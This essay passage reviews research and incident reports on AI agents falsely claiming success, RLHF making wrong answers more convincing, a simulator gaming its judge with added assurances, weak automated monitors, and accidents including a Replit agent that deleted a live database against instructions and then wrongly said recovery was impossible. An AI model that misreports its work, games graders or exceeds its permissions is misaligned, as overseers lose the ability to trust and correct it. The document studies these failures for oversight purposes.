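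### Training on human approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training on approval makes wrong answers more convincing to people. They trained small language models on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

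For the questions, the reward came from a *reward model*, a model that predicts which outputs people will prefer. One version was trained on people's evaluations of similar arguments, and another on the preferences of chatbot users. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had judged programs by writing two or three simple tests.

The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the answers and ten students to judge the programs, without telling them which outputs came from a trained model. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program, and were paid more for correct judgements. They approved the trained models' outputs more often than the others, by 6 to 14 percentage points depending on the setting, although those outputs were correct only slightly more often, if at all. The next table shows how often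 evaluators accepted a wrong output.

| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, evaluations of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, chatbot users' preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators caught fewer errors after the model was trained, but not because they had become complacent. They used all their time on the questions both before and after training. They also spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. They missed more errors partly because the trained model's faulty programs were harder to read and more likely to pass the evaluators' own tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the models gave correct outputs more often, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often.

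The question-answering results are now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training code cut the passages so short that, in 86 to 88% of cases, the model did not have enough text to determine the answer. The reward models received none of the passage. Training under these conditions can make a model's answers more convincing but not more correct. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model gave the same letter in about 98% of its answers, whatever the question.

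A rerun of the version based on chatbot users' preferences used a newer model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%. With the newer model and the original faults, accuracy hardly improved, but it did not fall as the reward rose. So some of the original result may have depended on the older model as well as on the missing text.

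This criticism also has limits. Chandna and colleagues retrained models in only one of the three settings and did not repeat the tests with human evaluators. In the programming task, they found that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they did not measure how much this affected the results. They accept that training on approval can encourage a model to mislead people, and say this has already happened in commercial systems trained on users' feedback. But they argue that the experiment provides little evidence of how often ordinary training has this effect.

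The flawed version is still informative about judges that lack evidence. A reward model that has never seen the passage can reward an argument only for how it sounds, like a judge that reads an agent's report without the log. The first author told Chandna and colleagues that the judges in earlier work had not seen the whole passage either. But the corrected version restored the text to both the model and its judge, so it can't isolate the effect of withholding the text from the judge.

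### Automated judges and false success

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) tested whether automated judges notice when an agent falsely claims success. Most of the data came from 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations, in which agents handled tasks such as changing flights or processing refunds. Ordinary software compared the final state of the database with what the task required, so Advani knew which agents had failed.

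Five language models then judged a sample of about 300 conversations under several sets of instructions. Advani measured how well each judge separated false successes from real ones by the chance that it gave a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect judge 1. The best result was 0.64. Giving the judges the full task specification did not help, nor did telling them to go through a checklist.

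The judges did respond to whether an agent admitted failure. Advani paired agents that falsely claimed success with agents that admitted failure. Both agents in every pair had failed, but the judges considered the honest one more likely to have failed in 70 to 82% of pairs. If a developer used such scores as rewards, an agent would get a lower reward for admitting a failure than for concealing it, as in the example with 0.4 and 0.9. Advani did not train any models on these scores, so the study shows that the incentive exists but does not measure how strongly a model would respond to it.

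Confident closing language, which Advani blames for the judges' errors, is probably only part of the explanation. When everything the agent said was removed, leaving the user's requests and the tools' output, the best judge scored only 0.61. Judges apparently also struggle to tell from the records whether an agent made the right change.

In a second test, based on tasks in simulated personal apps, the judges saw only the sequence of operations each agent carried out. They did little better than guessing at separating false successes from honest failures, with a best score of 0.54. They tended to treat a longer sequence as a sign of success, even when the agent had only looked up information and changed nothing. Telling them that an agent can't complete such a task just by reading data helped one judge and made two others worse.

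Advani trained much simpler programs, which did better than the judges. These classifiers count words or operations and have no understanding of the task. On tasks that were not in their training data, they scored 0.83 for the customer-service conversations and 0.95 for the personal apps. When each method flagged the most suspicious 10% of customer-service conversations, the classifier caught 72% of false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. Half of the classifier's flags were false alarms, which is acceptable if a person reviews them.

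However, such a classifier would be a risky source of reward, because a model could learn to avoid the patterns the classifier recognises without becoming more truthful. Those patterns happen to accompany false success in one kind of task. When Advani trained the classifier on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, its score fell to about 0.7. In a preliminary test, rewriting agents' admissions of failure in a more confident style changed the verdicts of both classifiers and judges in 20 to 25% of cases.

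### Assurances learned during training

Advani's judges favoured claims of success, but the agents had not learned from those judges. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a case where training produced unjustified assurances. Its developers were building a simulator, a language model that predicts what a computer system would return when an agent uses it, so that agents can practise without a real system. An automated judge scored each prediction for qualities such as factual accuracy and consistency, and the developers used these scores as rewards.

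The simulator learned to add statements that an operation had succeeded and to repeat terms from the judge's instructions. Both raised its scores without making its predictions more accurate. The developers describe this behaviour and their remedies but do not say how common it was or how much the remedies reduced it.

As one remedy, the developers included tests in the reward. For some of the training data, a program could check whether a prediction was right, regardless of any praise in the text. The developers also told the judge to require an exact match wherever only one output was possible, and they hid the simulator's reasoning so that it could not praise its own work there.

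The tests had limited weight because the developers combined the judge's score and the test result in a ratio of nine to one. If they applied this ratio to each prediction, an assurance that raised all five of the judge's marks by one point would add 4.5 to the reward, while failing the test would subtract 2.5, leaving a net gain of 2. They had also tried asking a judge which of two predictions was closer to the real output, but the simulator learned slowly because the judge's choices were unstable when both looked plausible.

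The simulator may affect how agents behave, although it is not itself an agent reporting on its own work. An agent trained in it could receive messages that its actions had succeeded when the real system would have returned an error, and so learn that it did not need to check.

Yang and colleagues cite a similar case, in which an assistant trained with the SALMON method added statements to its answers calling them helpful or perfect. Its developers responded with a rule against judging its own performance. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* also cites 2026 work by Højmark and others, which suggests that reinforcement learning can make models more sensitive to what a grader appears to reward, sometimes making them less honest. These cases make the loop credible, but none measures how much of the overclaiming in current agents' reports comes from training.

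### Judges that check claims against evidence

Automated judges reject some confident statements. Yang and colleagues cite tests by Zheng and others in which persuasive responses that contained no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons judged by an earlier version of GPT-4. More carefully constructed attacks won more often. An empty response is also easier to reject than a false report about real work, because the judge can see that it is empty without a log of the work.

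FaithDetector provides better evidence. It found about seven in eight unfaithful claims by comparing reports with logs, and even its simpler baseline found about 60%. Advani's judges also had the logs of the customer-service conversations, so access to logs alone can't explain the difference in results.

Two other differences may matter more. FaithDetector runs on a 2026 model, GPT-6 Astra, whereas Advani's judges date from 2024 and 2025. It also answers a narrower question, since it is easier to decide whether the log contains an edit to a certain file than whether the agent did everything the customer needed under the company's rules. The two studies use different measures and tasks, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. Researchers could test this directly by giving a current model Advani's conversations and comparing its verdicts on the whole task with its verdicts when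 it checks one claim at a time.

Checking the result itself may work better still. In Advani's telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also inspect and change the device, only 3% of failures were false successes. The share was 45% in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks, where only the agent could change anything. Advani warns that the telecom tasks may differ in other ways, but the result is consistent with agents finding it harder to claim a success that the other party can see is false.

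This suggests that developers could score the work and the report separately. They could base the reward for the work on a test, then deduct some if the log shows that the report is false. In the backup case, a test that tried restoring the database would show that the repair should earn no reward, however confident the message was. An agent would then lose no reward by writing "I have not checked the contents of the backup file."

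### What developers reported in 2026

AI companies describe how they tested a new model for safety in documents called *system cards*. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* notes that Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for false claims that a task is complete. Anthropic also acknowledges in the Claude Opus 5 card that the model can pass on its subagents' claims to the user without verifying them. When this happens, the main agent oversees its subagents poorly, much like an automated judge that believes a report without checking it.

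OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists overclaiming success as a kind of misaligned behaviour in coding work. It says GPT-5.6 is more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, though rates remain low. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the highest rate in the card's chart is 0.251% of coding tasks from OpenAI employees. In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, the later GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

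OpenAI's figure of a quarter of a percent is the share of tasks with one kind of misaligned behaviour. It cannot be compared directly with the 37% of reports in which Yang and colleagues found an unfaithful claim, because they counted any claim that went beyond the evidence, including a wrong number of items on a list. The flags for Astra cover all serious misalignment, so the fall in their number does not show that false claims of success became rarer.

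Such figures also depend on how well the monitoring works. If an automated monitor tends to accept claims of success, as Advani's judges did, it will miss some false ones and the reported rate will be too low. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI similarly warns that the automatic labels used in its estimates of disallowed content can be imprecise for rare behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable. It also discusses models that reason about how they will be graded, which is a problem for any test that a model can recognise as a test.

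A developer could estimate how many false claims its monitor misses by testing it on reports that people have already checked against the logs. If the monitor flagged only half of the false reports, a measured rate of 0.25% would suggest a true rate of about 0.5%, as long as the test reports resembled ordinary ones.

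## Accident and incident investigations

Log audits and experiments count many errors but seldom trace one to the harm it causes. Accident investigators start from the harm and work back, reconstructing what each person saw and what they could have checked. Two of the cases below involve AI (a self-driving test car and a coding agent), and two involve only conventional automation (a cruise ship's navigation system and a post office accounting system). In all four, someone could have checked the system's output against other evidence.

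### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard, ran aground near Nantucket Island, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) and the Coast Guard began hearings four days later.

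According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the cable to the ship's GPS antenna came loose about 52 minutes after the ship left Bermuda. Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to *dead reckoning*, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed. The ship no longer corrected for wind and current, which slowly pushed it west.

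The receiver chirped for one second and showed the letters "SOL" and "DR" on a small screen in the chart room, behind the main console. It also marked its data as invalid, but the designers had not programmed the autopilot to read that mark. They expected a receiver without satellite data to send blank fields. So the map on the main console kept showing the ship on its planned route.

An alarm was supposed to warn the officers of bad position data by sounding if the GPS position and the autopilot's own estimate differed by more than 200 metres. After the cable failed, both systems estimated the position from the same compass and speed readings, so they agreed and the alarm stayed silent. An automated judge that makes the same errors as the agent it grades is unhelpful for the same reason. The officers had some reason to trust the silence, because on earlier voyages the alarm had usually sounded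 when the GPS data went wrong.

The captain also required a manual check, in which the officer on watch plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour. But the officers took the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the chart always matched the map. The receiver's small screen also showed "DR", though all the officers testified that they had not seen the letters. Bainbridge had described a similar problem with plant operators who copied readings into a logbook.

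The crew could have checked the GPS against an independent system, Loran-C, which uses radio stations on land. The ship's Loran-C receiver gave the correct position at the site of the grounding. The second officer did not use it to verify the GPS because he considered it a backup. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two systems at 17:00 and 18:00 on the last day and found their positions about a mile apart. If the ship drifted steadily, the positions should have been about 14 miles apart by then. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two systems.

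The officers could also have noticed that the water was too shallow. They normally set an alarm to sound when there was less than 3 metres of water under the ship, but they had left it at zero, the setting for harbours. At the usual setting, it might have warned them as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

Instead, a chance radar contact seemed to confirm the map. The chief officer was expecting to pass a buoy at the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes, and an object appeared on the radar at about the right time and place. Glare from the sunset kept him from seeing it, but he told the captain that the ship had passed the buoy. The object was probably a different buoy, about 15 miles from the expected one, that marked a wreck.

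The second officer, who took over at 20:00, never saw the next buoy. He told the captain that he had, because the GPS showed the ship on course. The captain said this report was one reason he did not verify the position himself. A person, rather than a machine, falsely reported a successful check because he already believed the display.

Lookouts reported red lights where none should have been visible, and later reported blue and white water ahead. The second officer acknowledged both reports but did nothing. When the ship suddenly veered, the captain ran to the bridge, switched on a second radar and saw Nantucket less than 10 miles away. The ship grounded before the helmsman could turn it.

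### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driven by an experimental automated system killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An employee sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the employee was streaming a television show on her phone and spent about a third of the trip looking down towards it.

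| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looked down |
| 5.6 | The system detected the pedestrian but classified her as a vehicle |
| 3.9 | The car came out of a curve, and an attentive driver could have seen her |
| 1.2 | The system determined that a collision was imminent, but held off braking for one second |
| About 1 | The operator looked up |
| 0.02 | The operator began to steer away |

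The system reclassified the pedestrian several times and ignored her earlier positions each time, so it never predicted her path. Uber had added the one-second delay because the system might raise false alarms. After the delay, the system would not brake hard unless it could avoid the crash completely. Uber relied on the operator to act in such an emergency. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start responding in time to prevent the collision.

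The Royal Majesty's officers had a convincing but incorrect map, while this operator only had to look through the windscreen to see the road. She told investigators she had been using the car's control tablet just before the crash, but its records showed no alerts or entries at that time.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and described her long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. It also found that Uber had done too little about that risk. Five months before the crash, the company had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the videos, which could have shown an operator using a phone.

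Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic braking, because their radar might have interfered with Uber's own. Volvo, which built the car, ran simulations suggesting that these features might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. When Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy, the factory-fitted system either avoided the dummy or slowed the car considerably. These tests are stronger evidence than an investigator's opinion about what would have helped, although a test track cannot reproduce every real road condition.

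Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in a separate statement that the company had been complacent too, because it dropped the second crew member when the tests were going well. The hypothetical company that checked less as its recorded error rate fell made a similar mistake. Landsberg also attributed the operator's behaviour to complacency, noting that she had made the same trip 73 times. That is plausible, but people also look at their phones while driving ordinary cars, so one crash can't show how much of her distraction was due to the automation.

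### The Post Office Horizon cases

In 2000 the British Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system, in its branches. Horizon recorded every transaction and calculated how much cash and stock a branch should hold. If a branch held less, the Post Office required the sub-postmaster who ran it to make up the difference. It also prosecuted some sub-postmasters and their staff for theft, fraud or false accounting. In *Hamilton & Others v Post Office Ltd* (2021), the Court of Appeal heard the cases of 42 people convicted between 2003 and 2013, and quashed the convictions of 39.

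Sub-postmasters noticed Horizon's errors and reported unexplained shortfalls soon after the system arrived. Internal documents show that some Post Office staff suspected Horizon as early as November 2000. But sub-postmasters could not dispute a figure within the system. They could only call a helpline, and the Post Office treated shortfalls as undisputed debts even when sub-postmasters had challenged them.

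Better evidence was available from Fujitsu, which supplied Horizon and held a complete record of what staff had typed, along with logs of known errors. The Post Office had a contractual right to this information but, as far as the Court of Appeal knew, had not disclosed the error logs in any of the 42 prosecutions. Defendants therefore could not effectively challenge the data the charges depended on. The judges said the Post Office "effectively sought to reverse the burden of proof", because it treated a shortfall shown by Horizon as a real loss unless the accused could prove otherwise.

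The law of England and Wales made this easier. The UK Government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that courts once required proof that a computer was working properly before they could accept its records as evidence. Since 2000, they have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. If a defendant shows that the software may have been faulty, the side relying on it must prove that it worked. But sub-postmasters needed evidence such as the error logs to show a possible fault. The presumption might have done much less harm if the Post Office had disclosed the logs.

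The prosecutions also produced misleading evidence about Horizon. In 2010 Rod Ismay, a senior Post Office manager, wrote a report defending the system. He argued partly that past prosecutions supported the view that sub-postmasters were guilty, but those prosecutions had themselves relied on Horizon. Some sub-postmasters had also falsified their accounts to hide shortfalls they did not accept and could not pay. In those cases a faulty figure could lead to a real offence, and the conviction made the figure look correct. The Court of Appeal observed that each successful prosecution seemed to reinforce the claim that Horizon was reliable.

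In his report, Ismay considered an independent review but decided against one. He warned that the Post Office would have to disclose any investigation in court, and that any sign it doubted its own system would halt all its prosecutions. The Post Office had considered a check and had reasons to avoid it, so "complacency" is a poor description, and better displays or more attentive staff would not have solved the problem.

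### The deleted Replit database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent when it deleted the live database, although he had told it not to make any changes. The agent then told him that he could not recover the data by returning to an earlier version, but he tried and it worked. Replit's chief executive publicly acknowledged the deletion and said it should never have been possible. This account rests mainly on the two men's public statements, so it is weaker evidence than an official investigation.

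The agent's false statement was discouraging, but it could have had the same effect as a false report of success. If Lemkin had believed it, he might have rebuilt the data by hand without trying the recovery. In *AgentSWE*, agents' admissions of failure were far more reliable than their claims of completion. But those admissions were about work the agents had done, whereas this agent was predicting what a recovery tool would do. An overseer should therefore test a claim that something is impossible if the test is quick and safe.

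These cases support the story of the empty backups only by analogy, because none of them involves an agent that falsely reported a repair to someone who then stopped checking.

### From one case to a rate

Investigators can sometimes establish which check would have prevented the harm, but not how often the same error occurs, because they rarely examine trips that end safely. If an officer on another ship had noticed "DR" on the screen and reconnected the cable, there would have been no accident to investigate.

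Counting accidents does not solve this problem. Suppose operators were looking at their phones in nine in ten crashes of test cars. That would be strong evidence that phones were dangerous if operators looked at them on one in ten safe trips, but not if they did so on nine in ten.

Uber could have made such a comparison. Its test cars had driven the route in Tempe about 50,000 times, and cameras inside them recorded the operators. A random sample of videos from uneventful trips would have shown how often operators looked away, and therefore whether the company had one careless employee or a widespread problem.

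### Hindsight and blame

When the second officer of the Royal Majesty saw red lights, he did not know, as readers now do, that they were on Nantucket. His map and chart seemed to agree, no alarm had sounded, and his colleague had reported passing the first buoy. To judge how suspicious he should have been, an investigator would need to know how often officers see unexpected lights or miss a buoy on voyages when nothing is wrong.

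Some criticisms do not depend on hindsight. The captain had ordered his officers to report any failure to see the buoy, and the second officer told him he had seen it when he had not. Comparing the GPS with Loran-C would have taken little time, so it was worth doing regularly even if the GPS almost never failed. This partly answers Moray and Inagaki's objection that nobody can call an operator complacent without first deciding how often the operator should have checked.

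The word "complacency" can still draw attention away from the equipment. BoatTest's *The Plight of M/V Royal Majesty*, a popular retelling, lists "navigational complacency" and fatigue among the causes. The NTSB ruled out fatigue. It blamed the officers for relying too much on automation, but also the cruise line's training and the design of the system. The installer had not connected the GPS receiver to a loud external alarm, which would have alerted the officers soon after they left Bermuda.

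The cause investigators focus on affects the remedy. The cruise line let the second officer go after the accident, but his replacement could have missed the same one-second chirp. The NTSB recommended alarms that continue until someone responds, and systems that compare positions from independent receivers. These changes would help even an officer inclined to trust the map.

One way to tell a personal failing from a design fault is to check whether other people in the same position made the same mistake. On the Royal Majesty, three watch officers and the captain all failed to notice for more than a day that the GPS had lost its signal, although the watch officers knew what "DR" meant. This suggests a shared cause, such as the equipment or their training, more than one man's carelessness. However, only the second officer claimed to have seen a buoy that he had not seen, which suggests a personal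 failing.
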